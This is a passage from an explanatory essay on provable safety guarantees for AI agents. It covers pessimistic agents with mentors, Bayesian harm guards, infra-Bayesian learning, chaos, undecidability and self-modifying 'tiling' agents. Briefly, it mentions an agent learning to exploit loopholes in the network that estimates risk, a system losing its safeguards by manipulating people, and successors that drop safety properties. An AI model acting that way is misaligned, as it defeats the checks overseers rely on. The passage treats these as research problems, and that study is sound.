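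Beyond a certain n, however, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Given a formal system that proves nothing false about programs, one can write a program that searches the system's proofs for a theorem of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and then prints p. The search program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the search succeeded, this program would be a short description of p, but when n is large, p has no description that short. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the limit is around n = 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

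This would rule out any safety proof that relies on the AI predicting well in every environment up to some high complexity, because nobody could prove that it does. It does not affect proofs that don't depend on how well the AI predicts, such as the one for the fire door's guard.

The sequences behind the theorem also take extremely long to generate. Legg gives a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all large n. It can fail only on a sequence that reaches this limit for infinitely many n. No environment that runs at a feasible speed does this, since the limit is already more than 10¹²⁰ steps at n = 400. But the predictor is also far too slow to use. To guess the digit after the first 100, it runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps in all.

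Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, reached a similar position from physics. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he cites an estimate that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and allows 10¹²⁴ for the next trillion years. He argues that models of the environment therefore need only finite memory, which removes the uncomputability. His agent scores each program by multiplying 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, by the probability the program gives to everything observed so far. One candidate program lists the observations, and so gives them a probability of 1. If that program has 1,000 bits, it scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Any longer program scores lower, so the agent only has to search programs of up to 1,000 bits.

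There are more than 10³⁰¹ such programs. Hibbard's argument makes the computation possible in principle, but he acknowledges that the search is impractical and that an agent inside a finite universe would lack the resources for his ideal calculations. He also shows that the best-scoring program may not be the true one, even after a very long history, which is a reason for an agent to keep considering several models.

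### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

A theorem about safe conduct can be proved without knowing the true environment. It can cover every environment in a large class, as long as the agent acts cautiously while it is unsure which one it is in. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

Their agent starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, and gives each a weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Before acting, it takes models from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β of the total. It then finds the lowest reward each possible plan would earn in any of these models, and picks the plan for which that reward is highest.

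For example, suppose four models have weights of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. Opening a valve is worth at least 0.7 in the first three models, but 0 in the fourth because it causes an explosion. Leaving the valve shut is worth 0.5 in all four. An agent with β = 0.95 considers only the first three models and opens the valve. An agent with β = 0.99 considers all four and leaves it shut.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

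Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their main safety result covers any event E that has not yet happened, such as the agent opening a particular valve. With high probability, the agent never causes the first occurrence of E, although the mentor may. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or that E is bad. This partly avoids the specification problem, because designers who cannot define "catastrophe" may still get an agent that avoids causing the first one.

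The proof uses a gloomy model, which matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the gloomy model and the true model make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule keeps their weights in the same ratio. As long as the gloomy model's weight exceeds 1 − β, it must be among the models the agent considers. Then any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent picks a plan with a better worst case or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

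### Why the true model keeps its weight

The proof must also show that a run of misleading observations is unlikely to drive the true model's weight close to zero, and the gloomy model's weight along with it. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1/1,000. Let W be 1 divided by its current weight, so W starts at 1,000.

Suppose W is 1,000 and the true model gives a light a 90 per cent chance of coming on, while the weighted average of all the models gives it 60 per cent. If the light comes on, Bayes' rule multiplies W by 0.6/0.9, which lowers it to about 667. If the light stays off, the rule multiplies W by 0.4/0.1, which raises it to 4,000. The light comes on 90 per cent of the time, so the average new value of W is 0.9 × 667 + 0.1 × 4,000 = 1,000, the same as before. The true probabilities cancel in this way whatever they are, so W never rises on average.

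For the true model's weight to fall to 1/100,000, W would have to reach 100,000. If W were the price of a share, somebody who bought at 1,000 and sold at 100,000 would multiply their money by 100. If the chance of ever being able to do this were more than 1 per cent, buying the share would be profitable on average, which is impossible because W never rises on average. So with probability at least 99 per cent, the true model's weight never falls below 1/100,000, however many observations there are and whatever the agent does. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value.

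Cohen and Hutter conclude from this that the agent never causes E with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/g, where g is the gloomy model's starting weight. If g is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. More elaborate events have gloomy models with smaller weights, so the same guarantee for them requires even more pessimism.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The true environment must be among the agent's models.
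- The gloomy model must be among them too. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can recognise within similar limits.
- E must not have happened already. Once it has, even through the mentor's mistake, the theorem gives no further protection against it.

The agent also cannot distinguish a new disaster from a new cure, so it avoids causing either. Some new events are unavoidable, such as the agent acting in its thousandth second. If the gloomy model for this event has enough weight, every plan at that moment has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has to ask the mentor unnecessarily.

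Cohen and Hutter say only that the agent will eventually match its mentor, not how soon, because general environments contain traps. For example, one of two identical levers might give reward forever while the other destroys the machine. An agent with no other information can't learn which is which without risking the machine's destruction.

Later work deals with traps by adding assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let an agent consult a mentor and apply what it learns in one state to similar states. They measure regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with a good strategy. They prove that regret and the number of questions the agent asks both grow more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

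*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can always decline to act, for a reward of 0. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but can be negative by any amount. The agent learns only in situations similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake cannot be catastrophic. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent of this kind can make its average loss shrink to zero. The paper's bound on loss also worsens exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation, so it is most useful when there are only a few.

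### From unprecedented events to the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bound on the true model's weight to design a runtime guard, which estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this approach covers kinds of harm that have happened before. It requires data about harm, and the paper leaves how to obtain that data to future work.

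The guard uses several theories of the world, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. If it averages their estimates of the danger, the wrong theories may outweigh the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the danger, but a single far-fetched theory can block every action. The guard therefore ignores theories that have become implausible enough.

If the true theory starts with a weight of 1/1,000, there is a 99 per cent probability that its weight will never fall below 1/100,000. The simplest version of the guard multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, takes the largest result and divides it by 1/100,000. This gives a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm, but the limit is often useless. For example, a theory with a weight of 1/1,000 that predicts harm with certainty produces a limit of 100, even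 though probabilities never exceed 1.

A better version goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total counted so far. The guard's estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts. In this example, if α is below 1/100,000, there is a 99 per cent probability that the true theory always stays on the list, and therefore that the true risk never exceeds the guard's estimate. When the observations are independent samples from one fixed source, a less cautious method works after enough data, but the theorem gives no figure for how much data is needed.

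Bengio and colleagues tested these guards in a simulated gambling game with ten options. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. With α close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With middling values of α, the guard performed much like one that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The formal guarantee gives no information here once α reaches 1/1,024.

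The threshold for blocking an action also matters, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over a system's lifetime. Even with the true theory, a guard that allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion let many games end in one. At 10 per cent each, 25 actions in a row have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

### When the true environment is not in the class

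All these Bayesian guarantees assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. If the true model is missing, its starting weight is zero, so the theorem's lower bound on its weight is also zero, which holds trivially for any weight.

For example, suppose a guard in a hospital has two theories about a robot trolley: it hits someone on either 1 trip in 1,000 or 1 trip in 100. In fact, the trolley hits a child on half of its trips during school visits and is safe the rest of the time. If 1 trip in 500 takes place during a school visit, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so the guard grows more confident in the first theory as it collects more of the same data. During the next visit, even the second theory puts the risk at only 1 in 100, when the true risk is 1 in 2.

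Cohen and Hutter point out that a large enough class makes the assumption harmless. The class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate is large enough, but an agent that reasons over all of them, like AIXI, cannot be run. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any class containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world's computations far exceed the agent's.

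Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a broad, natural class that avoids this is still an open problem. In an extreme case from Legg's proof, a program defeats a predictor by running a copy of it and outputting the opposite of each prediction. An AI could face something similar if its opponents have its source code.

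### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, has developed a response called infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for every action, rather than a complete description of the world. Any distribution in the set may apply each time the agent takes that action. The agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

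For instance, a machine might have two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities each round. An infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first lever has been paying more, because past payouts don't help predict what the process will do next.

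The robot proofs relied on a hypothesis of this sort, that people walk at no more than 1 m/s. The engineers had to supply it, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can start with several such hypotheses and learn from experience. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for many classes of hypotheses, an agent's average reward approaches the best level that a true hypothesis guarantees, even if the environment is adversarial. In one of their examples, a household robot models its own movements with ordinary probabilities and the people around it only with sets of probabilities.

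Some hypothesis in the class must still be true. This requirement is much weaker because a hypothesis can leave out whatever the agent cannot model, but one that leaves out too much guarantees very little. The theorems also deal with average reward over many rounds, and a true hypothesis gives the same guarantees in every round, whatever the agent did before. This means no mistake can ruin the future, so the theorems exclude the traps that matter most for safety.

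Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a fast algorithm for a special case in which the hypotheses are systems of linear equations. Its total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so a game 100 times as long has about 10 times the total loss. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no known method solves their worst cases quickly.

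*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems. In one test, agents chose between two levers. In 99 per cent of the simulated worlds, each pull of the lever with the higher reward carried some chance of a catastrophic loss. A Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1 per cent of worlds were like this had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate was 4 per cent, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief.

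When only 1 per cent of worlds had traps, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was zero, compared with 1.5 per cent for a well-informed Bayesian agent, but its caution led to a median loss of 39.6 instead of 0.4. The experiment didn't test what happens when the true kind of world is missing from an agent's hypotheses. The misinformed Bayesian agent gave it a weight of 1 per cent, and the infra-Bayesian agent also included it, so the result shows the value of planning for the worst case but not the value of partial hypotheses.

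### Ideal agents and agents that someone could build

Aryal et al. and Bengio et al. tested small agents that anyone can run. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is fast enough for larger problems, but only of the restricted kind it handles. AIXI is impossible to build. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple class of models, and nobody has a version that could handle the wider world.

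One reader of Nintil argued that proofs about ideal agents are still useful because these agents are more powerful than any real AI, so methods that make them friendly should almost certainly work on real ones, with some caveats. This inference is unreliable for the pessimistic agent, because its guarantee can depend on a pessimistic model with a weight of one in a million or less. If a programmer kept only the agent's thousand most likely models to reduce computation, its predictions might hardly change, but the programmer would probably remove the pessimistic model and so lose the guarantee.

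Cohen and Hutter say only that practical approximations may preserve their results. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the weights with neural networks, and they list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. They particularly worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the network that estimates risk.

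## Chaotic environments: what can still be guaranteed

An agent that has the right equations for its environment may still be unable to predict the results of its actions. In a chaotic environment, tiny errors in measuring the present state grow until the forecast is worthless. Jilk's objection to proofs about outcomes is partly based on this. He separates verification, which shows that an agent follows its rules, from validation, which shows that following the rules leads to good results. Validation needs a model of the world, and he argues that we lack a good enough one because of chaos, because our physics is incomplete, and because our models of people are weaker still. He concludes that attempts at validation are "futile" if we care about what happens in the physical world.

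In his view, restricting the agent's abilities doesn't restore the guarantee. Nobody fully knows the consequences of actions, so nobody can clearly tell restrictions that ensure good outcomes from those that still allow bad ones.

Only some outcomes have to be predicted in some detail before they can be guaranteed, although Jilk's argument assumes that all do. A very small chaotic system shows the difference.

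### How quickly a forecast fails

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a sequence that, for almost every starting value, never settles into a fixed value or a repeating cycle. Starting from 0.3, the sequence continues with 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.9943, and about 0.0225.

The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate. Runs that start a tiny distance d apart are roughly d × e^(λn) apart after n steps, while that distance stays small. For a rule f with slope f′(x), λ is the average of ln|f′(x)| over the points visited in a long run. A positive λ means that small errors grow exponentially, which is the usual test for chaos in a system that stays within a limited region.

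Here the slope is 4 − 8x. It is 3.2 at x = 0.1, so an error there more than triples in one step, and it is 0 at x = 0.5, where errors shrink. The average is λ = ln 2, or about 0.69, so errors double at each step on average. The change of variable x = sin²θ shows why. It gives 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

If we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰ and the error doubles at each step, it grows to about 0.86 after 33 steps. That is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the starting value ten billion times more precisely would give us only another 33 steps.

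### Bounds that survive chaos

The next value, 4x(1 − x), equals 1 − (2x − 1)². If x is between 0 and 1, so is (2x − 1)², and therefore so is the next value. By the invariant method, x stays between 0 and 1 forever. The proof works for any starting value between 0 and 1, so it doesn't matter how accurately that value was measured.

If we change the 4 to 3.8, the motion is still chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.43. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ now makes the forecast useless after a little over 50 steps. But the next value is always 0.95 − 3.8(x − ½)², which cannot exceed 0.95. If values above 0.96 would damage a machine, x will never reach them, even though nobody can predict what x will be an hour from now.

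The second bound also has a margin the first lacks. Suppose something outside the model shifts x by up to 0.01 at every step. With 3.8, x still stays between 0.13 and 0.96 once it is in that range. With 4, a shift could push x to 1.0001. The next value would then be about −0.0004, the one after that about −0.0016, and x would keep falling towards minus infinity.

Physical systems have bounds of this sort too. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when pushed hard enough. If each rod is a metre long, the tip can never be more than two metres from the pivot, so a fence three metres out keeps people beyond its reach. A proof by invariant doesn't require solving the equations of motion. It can therefore work even when the lack of a convenient solution limits prediction, as it does in Jilk's example of the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies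 under gravity.

Where no useful bound exists, long-run statistics may help. With the rule 4x(1 − x), x is above 0.9 on about 20.5 per cent of steps in the long run, for almost every starting value. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, compare this with the weather. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September next year.

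A statistical guarantee is weaker than a bound because it limits how often something happens, not whether it ever does. "Almost every" also allows exceptions, such as a run that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's actions don't change the statistics. For example, past temperatures are a poor guide to next September's if the agent has been altering the climate.

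### Controlling chaos with small corrections

An agent can also keep measuring its environment and correct errors before they grow. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that tiny adjustments to one setting of a chaotic system can make it follow a repeating motion. Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues explain in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems* that a chaotic system contains infinitely many such motions. They are all unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but a controller can hold it there.

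The rule 3.8x(1 − x) leaves x unchanged at 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368. The slope there is −1.8, so an error e becomes −1.8e at the next step and x soon drifts away. Suppose a controller can change the 3.8 by a small amount c, which moves the next x by about 0.194c when x is near 0.7368. The controller can then cancel the error by choosing c = 9.3e. It waits until x comes within 0.005 of 0.7368, then changes the 3.8 by less than 0.05, which reduces the error to about 0.0002. After that, much smaller changes are enough.

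The controller needs only small pushes because the sensitivity that ruins forecasts also magnifies their effect. The method does not require equations for the system, since the controller can estimate the repeating value and the slope from past measurements. Experimenters tested it on a physical system later in 1990 and switched between two repeating motions at will.

A controller needs to forecast only as far as its next correction. The same principle applies to the robot that always leaves room to stop, which looks barely more than a second ahead. But the controller has to measure often enough and act quickly enough, and disturbances must be small enough for it to correct. Ott and colleagues identify noise as an important issue, along with the wait before the system first comes close to the desired motion. The system is still chaotic during that wait, so the method gives no protection.

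### Where the objection holds

None of this helps when harm depends on the exact path. Suppose a value of x between 0.60 and 0.61 is harmful at step 100 but at no other step. Knowing that x stays between 0 and 1 doesn't rule out harm, because the harmful values lie in that range. To forecast step 100 to within 0.005 under the rule 4x(1 − x), we would have to know the starting value to about 32 decimal places, more precision than any instrument can provide. Someone who had to promise that a particular town will have no storm on a particular day next year would face the same problem.

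Small actions can also have large, delayed effects on people. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that her bank looks short of cash. She moves her savings and tells two friends, and a month later the bank may have failed, or nothing may have happened. A proof that the chatbot's answer is safe would need an upper bound on how many people will pass the story on, and no theory of human behaviour provides one. Markets raise the same problem, although institutions can sometimes impose bounds that natural systems lack. A stock exchange that halts trading after a steep fall limits how far prices can drop in one session, but not over a month.

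The bounds used so far all came from algebra, the length of a rod, or how fast people walk. If nobody knows a bound on the environment, there is nothing to build an invariant from, and this is the more serious half of Jilk's objection. A proof can often work around chaos, which limits forecasts even when the science is complete, but incomplete science makes the bounds themselves unreliable.

Jilk is also largely right that restricting an agent still leaves it ways to cause harm, though some restrictions give clearer guarantees than he allows. If engineers bolt a robot arm to the floor, it cannot hit anyone who stays beyond its reach. But the arm might still assemble something dangerous that a person then carries out of the building. Jilk similarly notes that verifying microprocessors did not ensure that people would use them only to build good AI.

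### Why "never be a cause of harm" fails in a chaotic world

As Jilk pointed out, a rule against causing a person's death depends on what counts as a cause. Lawyers and philosophers often start with a "but for" test, under which an action causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a chaotic environment, this test is nearly useless for distant effects.

Suppose x changes to 4x(1 − x) at each step, and a value above 0.99 counts as a disaster. Disasters then occur on about 6.4 per cent of steps. If an agent nudges the starting value by 10⁻¹⁰, the runs with and without the nudge are practically independent by step 50. The nudge therefore has about a 6 per cent chance (0.064 × 0.936) of causing a disaster at that step, and the same chance of preventing one. If a disaster does occur at step 50 in the nudged run, there is about a 94 per cent chance that it would not have occurred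 without the nudge.

In a chaotic atmosphere, opening a door is a nudge of this kind. Years later, the weather differs from what it would have been, and storms kill different people. By the "but for" test, the robot that opened the door caused some deaths and prevented others. Keeping the door shut would have had the same kind of effects, so the robot has no action that is certain to satisfy the rule, and the standard is not viable in Jilk's terms.

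A better rule would forbid actions that noticeably raise the probability of harm, given what the agent could have known. This rule would allow opening the door, because nobody has reason to expect more deaths from opening it than from keeping it shut. But someone has to choose what counts as noticeable, how far ahead the agent must look, and which model to use for the probabilities. The rule also depends partly on what the agent could have known, not on outcomes alone. As with the rescue robot's beliefs, we would need separate evidence that the agent's model is accurate.

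### Moving objects that work as computers

Chaos limits forecasts only because measurements are imprecise. But for some physical models, there are long-range questions we can't answer even if we know the starting state exactly. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single particle bouncing in three dimensions can act as a computer.

Moore's construction begins with a kind of motion found in many chaotic systems. If we write the particle's position as a string of binary digits, each step moves the whole string one place to the left. Digits too small to notice at first eventually become the most important ones, so forecasting t steps ahead requires knowing about t digits of the starting position. Moore points out that this motion is chaotic but not complex, because if we know the digits, we only have to look up the right one.

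He then extended the rule slightly, so that each step replaces a few digits in the middle of the string according to a fixed table and shifts the string left or right. A Turing machine, the simple abstract computer from Turing's 1936 proof, does essentially the same thing when it reads a symbol on its tape, writes a new one and moves along. The particle's position can therefore hold the whole tape, with the digits of one coordinate storing the part to the left of the machine and the digits of another storing the part to the right. A finite number of curved mirrors can steer the particle so that each pass carries out one step of the program.

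The program halts when the particle enters a certain region. The halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the particle will ever get there. Long-run statistical averages for these systems can be uncomputable too. Moore notes that nearby paths in them typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so this unpredictability is not simply an extreme form of chaos.

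Even simpler systems can run any program. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved this in 1995 for an object moving through three-dimensional space divided into flat-sided regions. The object has a constant velocity in each region, so it moves in a straight line and changes direction only at the boundaries. Because such a system can run any program, no algorithm can always determine whether the object will reach a given point.

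Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes more recent examples. In 2021, Eva Miranda and her colleagues designed a theoretical fluid in which no general method can determine whether a floating duck ever reaches a certain place. Other researchers have invented materials whose basic properties are undecidable. As with computer programs, these results rule out a method that works for every case, but physicists can still work out individual cases.

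They also rely on infinite precision. Moore's particle stores an unlimited tape in the digits of its position, which works only if someone places the particle exactly and nothing ever disturbs it. The thousandth symbol on the tape might correspond to a distance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ metres, far smaller than an atom.

Ordinary chaos hinders this kind of computing. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) prove that Axiom A systems, a standard class of chaotic systems, cannot robustly simulate a computer capable of running every program. Some other kinds of system can simulate one. An environment can therefore be practically impossible to forecast without being undecidable in Moore's sense.

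### How noise can make safety decidable

Suppose random shocks move Moore's particle by up to 10⁻¹⁰ at every step. Since 2⁻³³ is about 10⁻¹⁰, any symbol stored beyond roughly the 33rd binary digit is lost. The particle then has a small, finite memory, and questions about finite machines are decidable.

In *Analysis of hybrid systems*, Fränzle (1999) turned this idea into a method for proving safety. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns the heating on and off while the temperature rises and falls. Fränzle's method can fail only on systems that are safe only if there is no noise at all. He considers such systems unlikely in practice, and a cautious engineer would not want to approve one. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), his result makes safety decidable for systems that stay within a bounded region and are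 robust, meaning they are either unsafe or still safe with some small amount of noise.

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, proved similar results for several other kinds of system, including the one with flat-sided regions. Two searches running side by side show why robustness makes the question decidable:

- One search follows the exact system and stops if it reaches the bad state.
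- The other adds noise of size ε, divides the space into finitely many small cells, and checks whether the noisy system could get from the starting cell to the bad one. If it could, the search tries again with a smaller ε. If it could not, the system is safe, and the search stops.

If the system is unsafe, the first search eventually detects this. If it is safe with a margin, the second search succeeds once ε is small enough. Both searches run forever only if the system is safe without noise but arbitrarily small noise could make it unsafe.

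Asarin and Bouajjani were surprised to find that noise alone does not make everything decidable. They studied what a system can reach at every nonzero noise level, however small. The difficulty appears with a program that uses more and more tape if it never stops, when noise can change symbols only far from the part of the tape in use. The program can be altered to raise an alarm if it reads a special symbol that it never writes itself. If the program stops, noise that is far enough away has no effect, and there is no alarm. If the program runs forever, it eventually reaches tape that the noise may have changed, however far away that is, and may find the special symbol there. Deciding whether an alarm is possible at every noise level would therefore solve the halting problem.

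Whether noise makes reachability decidable also depends on how noise is defined. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) count a state as reachable only if a whole bundle of similar paths leads to it. They prove that reachability is still undecidable for a common class of hybrid systems. A bundle can be as thin as a particular computation requires, so no fixed amount of noise erases the memory. They argue that undecidability is therefore inherent in systems that mix continuous motion with switching, rather than a side effect of assuming infinite precision. Their theorem does not contradict Fränzle's, in which disturbances push the system off course as it runs.

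### Searching for a proof automatically

In *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable*, Ratschan (2014) extended the positive results to a very general class of hybrid systems. "Quasi-decidable" means his algorithm always finishes if small changes to the system would not alter the answer, but may run forever otherwise. In *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ratschan (2017) argues that the algorithm covers the cases that matter in practice, because engineers usually design systems to tolerate small changes.

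*Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) notes that no algorithm can decide whether a hybrid system is robust. A search for the answer that has already run for a week may therefore finish the next day or never.

*Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* (Neumann, 2025) gives an algorithm for determining whether a point ever leaves a given set as a rule moves it step by step. The algorithm draws slightly oversized regions around the places the point visits. If one of these regions lies wholly outside the set, the point has escaped. If the rule maps the combined regions into themselves, and they lie safely inside the set, the point can never leave. Otherwise, the algorithm follows the point for more steps and with greater precision. Neumann proves that the algorithm finishes on every robust case and that no correct algorithm working from such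 approximations finishes on more cases.

With the rule 3.8x(1 − x) and the set of numbers from 0 to 0.97, the algorithm has the kind of region it needs, because the rule sends everything between 0.1 and 0.96 to somewhere between 0.14 and 0.95. With 4x(1 − x) and the set from 0 to 1, the algorithm never finishes, because an arbitrarily small change to the rule could let the point escape. Yet the one-line proof showed that the point never escapes under the exact rule. An algorithm that requires a margin can therefore miss a proof that a person finds at once, but that proof depends on the model being exactly right.

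Neumann's algorithm also fails on some easy cases where the set is infinite. For example, a point that starts at 1 and doubles at every step never becomes negative, but it eventually leaves every finite region. Neumann solves this for a large class of simple systems by first mapping the infinite space into a finite one.

### What the results require, and what they cost

Most of the positive results rely on the assumption that the system stays within a bounded region. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations can robustly simulate Turing machines*, a 2021 paper, shows that some smooth systems described by only one or two numbers can run any program despite small errors. The argument about lost digits doesn't apply to these systems because their numbers can grow without limit. Such a system can store its tape as a very large whole number instead of a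 string of tiny digits, so an error of 0.1 is too small to change which number is stored.

Random noise can also make long-run statistics computable for a system confined to a bounded region. Braverman and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every level of evenly spread noise, even if the statistics are uncomputable without it. With bell-curve noise and some further conditions, the computing time grows only moderately with the number of digits required. They conjecture that noise removes all uncomputable behaviour from any system described by finitely many numbers. The 2021 result suggests that this conjecture must be limited to bounded systems.

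*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) relates the computation needed to answer a question about a system to how much noise the system tolerates. Each extra digit of precision that affects the answer acts as extra memory for the system. If the number of these digits grows only moderately with the size of the problem, an algorithm can decide whether the system reaches a given state using a moderate amount of memory, which puts the problem in the complexity class PSPACE. This requires that the rule governing the system is quick to compute and does not stretch distances too much.

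Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that for some classes of these systems the problem is also as hard as anything in PSPACE. No known method solves the worst cases of such problems in a reasonable time. For example, dividing space into cells gives about 10⁶⁰ cells when the noise is 10⁻¹⁰ and there are six quantities that each range from 0 to 1. More noise would mean fewer cells, but would also make it harder for the system to be safe.

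Noise helps much less with ordinary computers, because engineers design them to suppress it. Braverman and colleagues mention that a computer could run any program reliably if its memory were unlimited. Real memory is finite, but even a laptop has far too many possible states to search. An AI connected to the internet acts on a world that contains billions of such machines. If harm depends on what their programs do next, anyone trying to prove the AI safe has to either restrict what it may send them or prove something about the particular programs that receive it.

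## Keeping the proof valid when the system changes itself

A safety proof covers one program. If the computer that runs a hospital fire door replaces its own software overnight, the proof about the old program is still true, but it doesn't cover the new program that now runs the door. Engineers who write new software can prove it safe before they install it. An AI that rewrites itself, or builds other AI systems, may do so too often for people to prove each new version safe.

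The designer therefore has to prove that the system will preserve its safety property when it changes itself. "This program never shuts the door on a person" becomes "this program never shuts the door on a person, and never installs a successor that lacks this whole property". A successor is a new version of the system, or a new agent, that the system builds. The proof can then treat a change of program as another kind of step and the property as an invariant, so if the first program has it, every later one does too.

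Researchers say that a property "tiles" if it repeats from one version of a system to the next, like a pattern on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan by Abram Demski, treats tiling as a question of when one intelligent system can trust another that it is about to create or alter. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) adds that a system might lose its safeguards indirectly, by manipulating the people around it.

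### Ten thousand changes

Suppose a system changes itself 10,000 times, and each change independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of leaving it safe. The chance that every change leaves it safe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise this to 99 per cent, the failure rate would have to fall to about one in a million per change. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence, and they would have to repeat those trials for every change.

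This is why Yudkowsky wanted proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of a 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff, he writes that he wants each change to add no significant independent risk of catastrophe, though he does not hope for absolute safety. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a 2005 version of the argument, in which a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the formal system is consistent, because all the steps depend on the same axioms and rules. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms are false, there is still a 99 per cent chance that all 10,000 proofs are right.

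If a formal system is consistent, its proofs that a program never does something are correct. If the program did do it, a finite run would show this, and the system could prove that the run occurs, contradicting the first proof. For proofs that something eventually happens, the axioms also have to be true, which is the condition Yudkowsky gave in 2013.

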